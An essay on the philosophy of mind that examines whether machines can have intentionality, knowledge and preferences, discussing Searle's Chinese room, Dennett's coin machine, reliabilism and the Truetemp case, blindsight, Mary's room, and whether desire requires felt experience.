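John Searle, an American philosopher, thought that only something with a mind could be the source of intentionality, the property of being about something. He distinguished *intrinsic* intentionality, which a person's thoughts have in their own right, from *derived* intentionality, which marks on paper get from the people who write and read them. An encyclopaedia is about thousands of things, but only because people made it for people to use. Putting it on a computer that answers typed questions doesn't change this. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle gave a similar explanation of why people say an automatic door "knows" when to open. Tools extend our purposes, so we naturally talk as if they had some of our understanding.

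His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story.

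Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To someone outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. When he follows the rules for Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

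The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies, including the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a larger system that understands Chinese. That system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle inferred that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him. That inference looks weak, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as the roundness of a car's wheels.

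A defender can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that the only evidence for a second understander is the quality of the answers, and that whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. This is fair, but his own evidence has the same problem. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but people also disagree about whether that shows the system doesn't.

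In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with a camera and motors, so its symbol for hamburgers depends on hamburgers and helps the robot find them. Searle thought this reply conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough, and he thought the camera and motors wouldn't help. The man could sit inside the robot. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would go on matching shapes.

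The concession is real, because the original room is connected with hamburgers only through the people who wrote the rules and the stories. Anyone who thinks knowledge requires dependence on the world, or use in it, should agree that something is missing. But in the rest of his answer, Searle again looks for understanding in the man. A single neuron in Searle's brain doesn't know that its signals come from a hamburger either, and nobody concludes from this that Searle doesn't know. Whether a knower must be conscious is a further question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that critics might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

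### Who decides what counts as a one?

Searle's Chinese room argument (1980), meant to show that symbols don't determine their own meaning, took for granted that a computer at least manipulates symbols. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) withdrew even this, arguing that physics doesn't determine what counts as a symbol. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, but people could build a computer from cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons, because all that matters is that somebody can treat its states as ones and zeros.

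Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the right structure. This resembles Putnam's claim about the rock, and Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude such cases. Chalmers's reply to Putnam therefore doesn't address Searle's main point, which is that even a well-made circuit computes only relative to somebody who assigns roles to its states. He said that we might find rocks shaped like chairs, but they wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used them that way.

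A simple circuit shows why this is plausible. It has two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

If an engineer decides that 7 volts means "yes", a circuit's output may be "yes" only when both inputs are, so the circuit computes "and". If the engineer chooses 4 volts instead, the same circuit's output is "yes" when at least one input is, so it computes "or". Nobody could tell from examining the circuit which of the two it really computes. If an artefact's knowledge depended on which function it computes, that knowledge would depend on the engineer.

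But suppose each input comes from a gauge that gives 7 volts when water rises above a mark, and an output of 7 volts starts a motor that shuts a floodgate. The floodgate then shuts when, and only when, the water is above both marks. This holds whichever voltage people call "yes", and would hold even if they had no names for either. The labels affect how engineers describe the circuit, but not what its states depend on or cause. Searle held that hearts intrinsically pump blood, so he should accept facts of this kind as intrinsic too.

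Searle was also right that nobody defines "symbol" in terms of physics, but the same is true of "predator", and foxes were predators before anyone existed to classify them. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) responds to several of his arguments for treating a machine's symbols as less than objectively real.

Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner makes a similar claim in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), though he says his findings don't reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). He calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" and thinks that an agent with experiences has to divide continuous physics into a finite alphabet of meaningful states. DNA is a difficult case for this view, because cells were responding to its four bases as four distinct kinds billions of years before any mapmaker described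 them.

### Recipes that list a cake

David Marr's theory of vision holds that the visual system turns the pattern of light on the retina into a description of the objects in view. Searle asked who was supposed to read this description. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* (2025), ask the same question about maps in the brain. Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake, even a small one, as an ingredient. Likewise, a theory of how animals understand their surroundings can't include a part that already understands those surroundings.

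Their main example is the cognitive map. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, proposed in 1948 that rats find their way using something like a map in the head. Neuroscientists later linked this map to the place-sensitive cells that Shea discusses. Guest and Martin accept that such cells exist but deny that pointing to them explains navigation. Researchers record activity in the brain, find that it correlates with landmarks or positions, and call what they have found a map. But the researchers themselves chose the landmarks and read the map. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall also correlate with the weather, but hardly anyone thinks the brick represents the weather.

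In Guest and Martin's terms, such theories have a hidden human in the loop, the scientist. They say that a model should work in the same way whoever runs it, and that people should be suspicious if it works only for its supporters. They make a related complaint about artificial intelligence systems, which often rely on people to label data or give feedback on answers. They call this "human cognition masquerading as a formal model". Kelvin's tide predictor does well by their first standard, because it draws the same curve whoever turns the crank. It would fail as a complete account of how a harbour pilot knows the tides, because it leaves out what the pilot does with the curve.

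This shows that some theories seem to work only because they tacitly assume a reader, but not that every theory must. Guest and Martin would accept the cognitive map if scientists can specify the mechanisms that connect it to fixed features of the surroundings and use it to plan a route, but they think nobody has found these mechanisms yet. Shea thinks that rats have such a mechanism for choosing routes. The disagreement is partly about rats, so more experiments could help to settle it. Neither side requires the mechanism that uses the map to be a person.

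### Who reads the reader's map?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out in 1949 that if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of planning, nobody could ever begin. The view that every map needs a reader has the same problem. According to Eby, a rock is about the moon because an observer's map connects the two. But that map must itself be about the rock and the moon, so it needs a second observer, whose map needs a third. If every map needs a reader, without exception, then no map is about anything, including the maps in people's heads.

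Eby might accept this conclusion and say that brains project aboutness onto a world that has none. But a brain that projects something onto the rock, and not onto the table beside it, must have some state that is about the rock. The explanation therefore relies on the aboutness it was supposed to explain away.

Searle avoids the regress because he thinks that some states need no reader. He holds that specific brain processes cause intentionality, just as other biological processes cause digestion. This view is consistent, but it doesn't specify which features of brains cause intentionality or how to recognise them elsewhere. It also leaves room for Eby's claim. Searle wrote that "only a machine could think", and meant brains and any machine with equivalent causal powers. He denied that a program alone could give a machine these powers, but Eby spoke of knowledge in mechanical form and never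 said that it had to be a program. On Searle's view, an artefact with these powers could know things with nobody else present.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed another solution, which was to replace the clever reader with a team of stupider ones. Searle illustrates this with a computer that multiplies six by eight by repeated addition. It adds by converting the numbers to binary and following a simple rule, and at the lowest level there are only switches that flip between two positions. A switch needs no intelligence, so no inner reader is left. Searle objected that someone still has to treat the switch's positions as one and zero.

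The regress can stop at a part that responds to a map without reading it, such as the floodgate's motor. The motor only has to start at 7 volts, without treating the voltage as a one or as anything else. Similarly, in an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, and no part has to interpret the bend as "cold". Dennett inferred from a program's success that no hidden reader was left. Guest and Martin rightly warn against this inference, because a program can succeed when people have supplied the difficult part. Someone would have to check where the program's rules and data came from.

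Someone who thinks a map needs a reader can still say that a motor's response doesn't make the voltage *about* water. The response lets the system work without an interpreter, but something else has to determine what the system's states are about. Functions that come from selection or learning are one candidate.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's own answer, worked out in the 1980s, begins with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops into the slot, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q and releases a drink. Sometimes a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q, and we say the machine has made a mistake.

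Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, so drinks machines can't distinguish them. The owner of the local Pepsi franchise picks this machine because it can detect quarter-balboas. The same coins still put it in the same physical state, but that state now means "quarter-balboa". If someone inserts an American quarter and gets a drink, the machine has made a mistake, though the same event would have been correct in Ohio.

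This example seems to support Searle. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the difference in meaning must come from the people who use it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed the example as irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett accepted this description of the drinks machine but argued that people's intentionality is derived too.

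He asked his readers to imagine sleeping in a capsule until 2401 so that they can see the twenty-fifth century. They build a robot to carry the capsule and protect them. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and compete with other people's robots for supplies, so they design it to make its own plans. It may form alliances, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon its sleeper. According to Searle and Fodor, all its apparent beliefs and plans would still have only derived intentionality, because the robot is a tool for keeping someone alive. But natural selection built human beings in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes. If a robot's origin as a tool makes its intentionality derived, then ours is also derived, from genes that have no understanding.

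Eby also compared people to built devices, and concluded that neither has preferences about reality. Dennett drew the opposite lesson, that if even human thoughts have only the kind of aboutness that artefacts have, then that kind is good enough for thought. He accepted that a thought does not always have a single definite meaning. As long as it is unclear what the machine in Panama is for, there may be no fact about whether its state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa", and he thought the same could be true of our thoughts.

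Not everyone who thinks artefacts can have minds accepts that consequence. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, but couldn't have it at the moment of its creation. A robot's engineers assign its first functions, but it could gain others through its own history of success and failure. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period in which a state is gaining its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong, and that nothing marks the change. But a vague boundary can still separate clear cases, as dusk separates day from night, so the objection is less serious than it sounds.

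It is also misleading to say that our intentionality derives from natural selection as a chart's derives from its users, because selection has no intentions to pass on. If selection can produce intentionality where there was none before, then a chain of derivation can begin without a reader. Searle and Dennett disagree about whether selection produces the right kind of intentionality.

### A plan that changes the world

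Nesov said that a model can include the actions available to the system that contains it. The system can use the model to pick the action with the best predicted result and perform it, so the world comes to match the plan. In Nesov's view, this mechanism links the plan to the world without needing an observer.

A ship's autopilot actively maintains the match between the ship and its planned route. If wind pushes the ship to the left of the route, the autopilot turns the rudder to the right. A rock that resembles the moon has no such mechanism, so if the moon changed shape, the resemblance would be lost.

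Eby didn't object to this as a description, but said it didn't show that a match is *inherently* about anything. He also questioned whether a system can act on the world itself rather than on whatever it models as the world. He said a thermostat "prefers" only that its sensor match its setting.

His second point is partly right. If someone puts a thermostat's sensor in a bucket of ice, the heating stays on however hot the room gets. The thermostat keeps the sensor at 20 degrees when it can, and controls the room's temperature only while the sensor's temperature rises and falls with the room's. So a mechanism of this kind doesn't by itself determine whether its states are about the room or the sensor.

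Suppose a better-equipped autopilot has a satellite receiver, a depth sounder and a radar, and ignores any instrument that disagrees with the other two. If one instrument fails, its reading may no longer match the plan, but the ship's position still does. The position explains the autopilot's behaviour better than any single reading, which is a reason to say that the plan is about the position. If all three instruments fail together, the autopilot's model will match the plan even though the ship has run aground. Changing the model is therefore physically different from changing the world, even when the system can't detect the difference.

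### A map that contains its own description

Eby's other argument was that a map can't represent its own relation to the territory without containing the territory. Nesov answered with the head that describes its own orbit. Eby replied that the real head and sun are distinct from the "head" and "sun" pictured inside the head, and that the description relates only the pictures to each other.

But describing a relation doesn't require containing the things related. A note in the corner of a chart that reads "1 centimetre on this chart is 1 kilometre at sea" describes a relation between the chart and the sea, even though the chart doesn't contain the sea. Eby could reply that the note is also just marks, which need a reader, but that would repeat his three-party argument, and the point about containment would add nothing to it.

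Perhaps the worry is that a complete self-description must go on forever. A program that prints its own text seems to need a copy of that text inside it, and the copy would need another copy. Programmers avoid this by using one piece of text in two ways, as this English instruction does:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

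Anyone who obeys the instruction writes it out exactly. They write the quoted words twice, first as an instruction and then as a quotation, and the two together make up the full text. The quoted words therefore don't need to contain a smaller copy of themselves. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result in 1938. For any computable procedure *f* that takes the text of a program and some input, there is a program *e* such that, for every input *x*,

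*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

*e* does whatever *f* would do if given the full text of *e*. If *f* counts characters, *e* can report its own length. If *f* predicts what a program will do in its first hundred steps, *e* can predict its own first hundred steps. Royce's exact map had to contain endlessly many smaller maps because each had to be drawn on the ground it depicted. A program can reconstruct its description when it needs it, so it can describe itself exactly without containing an infinite series of descriptions.

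This answers the charge that self-description is impossible, but it doesn't explain what makes a description about one particular thing. A quine's output matches its text, but that alone is just another structural correspondence. If two computers run copies of the same program, both have the same description, and nothing in the text determines which computer it describes. Similarly, a delivery robot's floor plan may have a dot for the robot's position, but something else must make the dot stand for that robot and not for an identical one in the next building. The robot's wheels and sensors can do this, because they move the dot when this robot moves, and the robot uses the dot to steer.

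Eby was right that a system can't step outside all its maps to compare them with the territory. The robot can check its dot only against more readings, which could all be wrong. This limits how certain the robot can be about where it is, but the dot can still stand for its position and be in the right place for the right reasons, even if neither the robot nor anyone else can confirm it.

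## The view that knowing needs a conscious knower

Some philosophers would accept that the dot on a delivery robot's floor plan correctly represents the robot's position, but deny that the robot knows where it is. They hold that a knower needs a reason to trust its beliefs, and that this reason must be available from the knower's own point of view. On one version of this position, only a conscious being has a point of view.

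Their opponents include reliabilists, who hold roughly that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Armstrong's comparison of beliefs to thermometer readings is an early example. Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, describes the broader position of externalism, which holds that a belief can have the right connection to a fact even if reflection could give the believer no assurance of this. Internalists think knowledge requires some such assurance. Externalism suits Eby because a process can be reliable without anybody being able to say so. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, writes that we might say a perfectly reliable thermometer "knows" the temperature. Beddor treats this as a metaphor but adds that on some theories human knowledge works in much the same way.

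### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In 1980 the American philosopher Laurence BonJour described a clairvoyant called Norman to argue that reliability is not enough for knowledge. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day it gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives a version in which no image or other experience comes with the belief. BonJour concluded that Norman has no justification for the belief and so does not know it.

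BonJour holds that people should accept a belief only if they have a good reason to think it true. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, quotes BonJour's complaint that externalism lets someone be "ever so irrational and irresponsible in accepting a belief" and still be justified. As far as Norman can tell, his belief about the President is no better than a hunch.

Keith Lehrer, another American philosopher, gave a similar example involving an artefact in 1990. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in a man called Mr Truetemp without his knowledge. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about it so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Does he know this? Lehrer answered "Surely not." He held that to know something, a person must have correct information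 and also some way of telling that it is correct.

If Lehrer is right that Truetemp lacks knowledge, an ordinary thermometer seems to have even less claim to it. But Norman and Truetemp are both conscious, so their cases show at most that a knower needs some grasp of its own reliability, not that it needs consciousness. Truetemp could acquire this grasp by recording for a month how often his thoughts matched a thermometer.

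A weather station could keep the same record by comparing its main sensor with a spare every hour and storing the error rate. It could also stop using the main sensor if the rate got too high. The station would then have information about how reliable its own readings are. An internalist who denies that this gives *the station* a reason needs to say what is missing, and consciousness is the obvious candidate.

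Internalists also have to say how far the demand for reasons goes. Truetemp's notebook helps him only if he can trust his eyesight and memory, which most people have never checked systematically. If he needs a reason to trust those too, he may need another reason to support that one, and so on without end. Otherwise, he may at some point be relying on a process simply because it works. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* argues that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

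### How reliabilists reply

Alvin Goldman, who did the most to develop reliabilism, agreed that Norman and Truetemp don't seem to know. He argued that people judge such cases by comparing them with a mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, which they originally sorted by reliability. Clairvoyance resembles the bad ways on the list, so people reject Norman's belief even when they are told that his power is reliable.

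Wallis tested this sort of explanation by removing clairvoyance from the story. His character Norm gets a belief from a perfectly reliable "process P" and has no other information about the matter. Wallis thinks it is contentious whether Norm knows, and that BonJour's example gets much of its force from people's healthy scepticism about psychics. But Truetemp's implant isn't a disreputable power. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, points out that if Truetemp's thinking matches nothing on the list, Goldman's theory should predict no clear verdict, yet many philosophers feel sure that Truetemp doesn't know.

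Nagel's own reply is that people naturally understand Truetemp's belief as unreliable. The implant puts a thought in his head, and he accepts it. People normally ask where an odd thought came from, but this check works only if they have relevant information. Truetemp has none and accepts the thought anyway. People who do this are usually wrong, even if the surgeon has arranged for Truetemp to be right. An internalist can answer that the implant also causes him to accept the thought, and does so only for thoughts about temperature, so the whole process is reliable. Nagel thinks people find this version hard to judge because they keep imagining Truetemp stopping to consider the thought as they would.

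Other reliabilists concede that reliability isn't sufficient and add a condition. Each condition has a different consequence for artefacts:

- Goldman required that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to drop the belief. A weather station that ignored a good spare sensor could fail this test, and no part of the test mentions experience.
- Jack Lyons requires beliefs that people don't infer from others to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's implant fails. A machine that had learned to use its sensors might pass, depending on what counts as innate in a machine.
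- Sanford Goldberg, in a chapter that Oliveira summarises, requires that members of our species could be expected to rely on the process. This would exclude clairvoyance, but it refers to human beings, so somebody would have to work out what it means for a robot.

Only Goldberg's condition involves people, and even that one doesn't require the knower to be conscious. It is hard to decide which condition is right when the main evidence is how people react to the examples.

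### Asking people about Truetemp

Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) argued that those reactions are too unstable to be evidence against reliabilism. They gave university students several short stories in different orders. In their version of Truetemp, a falling rock "rewires" Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, though he is unaware of this. One day he correctly believes that it is 71 degrees in his room. Students rated their agreement that he knows it is 71 degrees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

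Students who read about Charles first gave him an average rating of 2.8. The average was 2.4 among students who had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that two floor cleaners make a poisonous gas when mixed. It was 3.2 among students who had just read a clear case of ignorance, in which a man gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time.

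Later researchers mostly failed to find this effect. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports three attempts, one in Polish and two in English, in which the order made no difference. Another team then ran three much larger experiments online. Their results are below, alongside those of the original survey.

| Survey | Truetemp first | After clear knowledge | After clear ignorance |
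|---|---|---|---|
| Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, average rating | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,626 people, same story, average rating | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| 740 people, same story, "yes, he knows" | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| 555 people, Lehrer's story, "yes, he knows" | 61% | 65% | 68% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance. The third row is an exception. Jennifer Wright had found almost the same difference in 2010 with the same yes-or-no question: 40 per cent said that Charles knows after reading a case of clear knowledge, and 55 per cent after a case of clear ignorance. Another group among the 740 people in the later experiment first read about a woman looking at the only real barn among film-set fakes. In that group, 52 per cent said that Charles knows, compared with 26 per cent in Wright's study. The researchers leaned towards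 treating the whole exception as a false positive, but thought that order might matter under particular conditions.

So the original argument against trusting these reactions looks weak. But the later surveys don't support Lehrer much either, because about three in five people who read the story in nearly his own wording said that Truetemp knows. The form of the question also seems to matter more than the order of the stories. Among people who read about Charles first, those who answered on a five-point scale tended to agree that he knows, but most of those who had to choose between yes and no said that he doesn't.

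These surveys measure how willing people without philosophical training are to use the word "knows". Some of them may use it loosely, as in saying that a thermometer knows the temperature. An internalist can therefore dismiss the majority as careless, but would then find it hard to rely on the claim that Truetemp *obviously* doesn't know.

### Consciousness as the source of justification

In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Declan Smithies argues that only conscious beings can have justified beliefs. When someone consciously sees a cup, the experience gives them a reason to believe that a cup is in front of them. A philosophical zombie, a being that works exactly like a person but has no experiences, would on his view have no reason to believe anything. Smithies accepts that people have justified beliefs they aren't thinking about, such as the name of their street. He connects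 these beliefs to consciousness through the person's disposition to make conscious judgements.

Smithies's argument relies on the internalist idea that people must be able to work out by reflection what they have reason to believe. Reflection doesn't reveal whether a process is reliable, so he concludes that reliability can't be the source of justification. He thinks states tied to consciousness can be, because people can access those by reflection. The vulnerable step is the claim that this access requires experience. A computer can examine and report its own internal states, and if that is the right kind of access, a zombie could have it too without being conscious, so Smithies has to hold that only conscious access counts.

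Blindsight seems to offer a way to test this view in people. Patients with damage to the main visual area of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, but can often answer questions about what is there if an experimenter makes them guess. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., who had lost part of this area in an operation. He could point towards a light in his blind field and tell an X from an O if they were large enough. He insisted that he was guessing, and was surprised to learn how well he had done. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) reported on a man with damage on both sides of the brain who walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any, although he was not aware of seeing them.

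Smithies would say that D.B.'s vision gave him no reason to believe there was an X. Once the experimenters told him his scores, he could reason that his guesses were usually right, and he would then have evidence he was conscious of. Norman and Truetemp could get a reason in the same way.

But a reliabilist can also deny that D.B. knew there was an X, because he was only guessing and didn't *believe* it. Navinder Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) measured something close to this lack of belief in another patient, G.Y., by asking him to bet on his answers. G.Y. was right about 70 per cent of the time. At even odds, he would gain an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pounds for every pound he bet, so he should have bet as much as possible each time. He placed the larger bet on only about half of the trials he got right, so the information that guided his answers did little to guide his confidence.

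Both sides can explain this. Smithies's supporters can say that G.Y. lacked confidence because he lacked the experience that would have justified it. Their opponents can say that visual information reached the part of his brain used to choose an answer but not the part used to judge how far to trust it. An engineer could build a machine with or without that second connection. Since G.Y. apparently lost both the experience and the confidence, his bets can't show whether knowledge requires one or the other.

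A better test would be a patient with confident beliefs and no visual experience. In 1995 Ned Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has trained himself to guess without prompting, so that the thought "there is an X" simply comes to him. Nobody has found such a patient. If somebody did, philosophers would probably disagree about him as they do about Norman, whom he closely resembles.

Blindsight patients may also have some visual experience. Ian Phillips (2021) argues that they have severely degraded conscious vision and are cautious about calling it seeing. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested a similar idea in 1997. After correcting for caution, they found that a patient was better at choosing which of two presentations contained a target than at saying whether a single presentation did. People with normal vision, looking at very faint targets, showed no such difference. This suggests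 that caution isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that experience is absent. Researchers have to infer what a patient experiences from answers, bets and reports.

### Mary and the word "any"

Eby wrote that *any* knowledge of the territory can be reduced to mechanical form, so a single counterexample would refute him, even if most knowledge needs no experience. People's experiences are part of the territory, since they occur whatever anyone believes about them. Knowing what an experience is like seems to be a good candidate for a counterexample.

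The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson made this case in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she learns every physical fact about colour, including everything that happens in the brain when people see a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

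If Jackson was right, a complete physical description leaves out part of the world. A mechanism might still have the missing knowledge. Mary gets it when her brain enters a new state, and whether a machine could get it the same way depends on whether machines can have experiences. Her example is a serious problem for the claim that all knowledge can exist in a library, but less clearly a problem for Eby's claim about mechanisms.

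Jackson also held that the non-physical qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If so, they can't make Mary exclaim at the tomato or change her brain so that she remembers it. She would say and remember the same things if they were absent. Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires a belief to depend on the fact should therefore doubt that she knows about these qualities. Jackson later abandoned his argument about Mary, partly because he came to think that experience must be among the causes of our knowledge of it.

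Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, which leaves the physical facts complete. She can now recognise red by sight, remember seeing it and imagine it. Similarly, someone who learns to ride a bicycle may learn no new fact about bicycles. On this view, Eby's "any" still holds for knowledge of facts, and an artefact could presumably have the abilities too. A camera system can recognise red, store what it recorded, and later recreate a similar internal state without red light.

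Earl Conee objected in 1994 that someone can be able to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like. His character Martha is very good at imagining shades that lie between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between two reds she knows. She can now imagine it whenever she likes, but Conee thinks that until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it. If he is right, a machine with all of Mary's abilities might still lack what she learned.

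Another reply is that Mary does learn something, but only a new way of representing a fact she already knew. In John Perry's example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the person with the torn sack, and eventually realises that he is that person. He already knew that somebody was making a mess, but now he represents that person as himself, so he stops to fix the sack. According to Brian Loar (1990), Mary's new concept of seeing red similarly picks out a brain state she previously knew only by its scientific description.

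Machines, too, can represent one thing in two ways. A robot might have an engineer's description of the state its camera system enters in red light, and a separate way of recognising that state when it occurs. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot called RoboMary who has only black-and-white cameras but knows exactly how robots of her type respond to colour. She works out what state a red tomato would put her in and puts herself in that state. On Dennett's view, she learns nothing when she gets colour cameras.

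David Chalmers replied to views like Loar's with a dilemma about zombies. If Mary's zombie twin would gain the same new concept, the concept doesn't explain what Mary learns, because the twin has no experience to learn about. If the twin wouldn't gain it, no physical account can explain the concept. Someone who thinks zombies are impossible can reject the dilemma, but then has to explain why they seem conceivable. A machine without experience could have the new concept only if the concept contains a state with the same function as an experience, rather than an experience itself.

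### If knowledge needs experience too

The obvious basis for Eby's asymmetry between preference and knowledge was that only preference requires feeling, but Smithies's view undermines this. If he is right that justification comes from consciousness, and if knowledge requires justification, then a machine without experience can neither know the tide tables nor want high water.

At most, the argument from Mary shows that a machine without experience can't know what experiences are like. Such a machine could still know when the tide turns. If the argument is right, preference has something in common with one part of knowledge, and Eby would have to drop the word "any".

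Someone who wants to keep the asymmetry can reject both arguments and say that D.B. lacked only confidence, which a mechanism could have. But if accurate discrimination without experience can be part of knowing, wanting without awareness might equally be part of preferring. They still have to explain why preferring requires experience if knowing doesn't.

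## The view that preference needs subjective experience

Someone who thinks that an unfeeling machine can know when the tide turns, but can't want it to turn, needs a reason for treating wanting differently. The 2009 thread offers several at once, because it runs together three claims about preference:

- **Only a subject of experience can have preferences.** A machine that feels nothing prefers nothing, whatever it does. Nesov thought Eby believed this, and Eby denied it. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, defend a version of it for desires.
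- **Preferences are only ever about experiences.** People who say they want their friends' respect really want the feeling of having it. Eby argued for this in his exchange about the sister on Mars.
- **Preference is a label that brains project onto behaviour.** This was Eby's considered view, and he applied it to people as well as to thermostats.

None of these claims implies either of the others. Suppose a firefighter wants a child to get out of a burning building. If wanting requires feeling, only a conscious firefighter can want this, but she still wants the child's escape, not an experience of her own. Her desire is also real, not just a label that onlookers give to her behaviour.

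A hospital pump might set each dose by predicting how much pain the patient will feel. If the pump has preferences, they are all about experiences, but the pump itself has no experiences. So all preferences could be about experiences even if some things that have preferences feel nothing. It also wouldn't follow that preference is only a label, since old-fashioned hedonists, who think people only ever seek pleasure, regard the seeking as real.

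The label claim doesn't limit who gets the label or what the supposed preference is about. People say that a plant "wants" light, for example, and light is not an experience. If the label never fits anything, the other two claims are true, but only because there are no preferences that could be counterexamples. Eby also has to reword his claim about experiences, because if nobody has preferences, nobody can have preferences about experiences. He presumably meant that the process people mistake for preference is a comparison of imagined feelings.

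### Nothing matters to a thermostat

If a boiler breaks and a room cools to 5 degrees, that is bad for the tenant. The thermostat has failed to perform its function, but this isn't bad for the thermostat, because it doesn't mind the cold. A river reaches the sea by whatever route is open, flowing around a fallen tree if necessary. It is hard to say what, other than feeling, would turn producing an outcome into wanting it.

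The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave a human example in 1993. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add that his behaviour is flexible. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. This "radioman" is much cleverer than a thermostat, but he feels no attraction to turning on radios.

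Quinn thought that radioman has no reason to turn on radios, and left open whether he wants to. Smithies and Weiss argue that he doesn't want to. They hold that someone has a reason to do something only if it is rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one. By reasons they mean those that make an action sensible given what the person has to go on, whatever the outcome. When radioman reflects, he finds no consideration in favour of turning on radios. He can learn from watching himself that he keeps doing it, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it. If he felt attracted to doing it, he could notice the attraction by introspection, and it would present the act in a positive light.

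Their argument then has three steps:

1. A basic desire, meaning one that a person doesn't have for any further reason, gives that person a reason to act and needs no support from other reasons.
2. Only feelings of attraction or aversion, and dispositions to have them, can do this.
3. Every basic desire is therefore a feeling of this kind or a disposition to have one.

The view refers to dispositions so that it covers desires people aren't feeling at the moment. Someone who can't stand tomatoes may avoid them at a salad bar while deep in conversation, without any feeling of disgust. The view is restricted to basic desires because people who take cod liver oil for their joints needn't feel attracted to the oil. They want it only because they want to avoid pain.

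On this theory, someone can also want something without acting to get it. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like other people's but doesn't motivate him to avoid it. In Smithies and Weiss's version, he even tries to prolong it. They say he still wants the pain to stop, because it feels awful to him. Many people would agree, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants.

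Step 2 is the most doubtful, because Smithies and Weiss reach it by ruling out the alternatives they can think of. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that how these experiences feel explains why they give people reasons, and proposes that their function explains it instead. If Shaw is right, it is an open question whether a state that nobody feels could perform the same function. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, holds that emotions and similar states can occur without consciousness.

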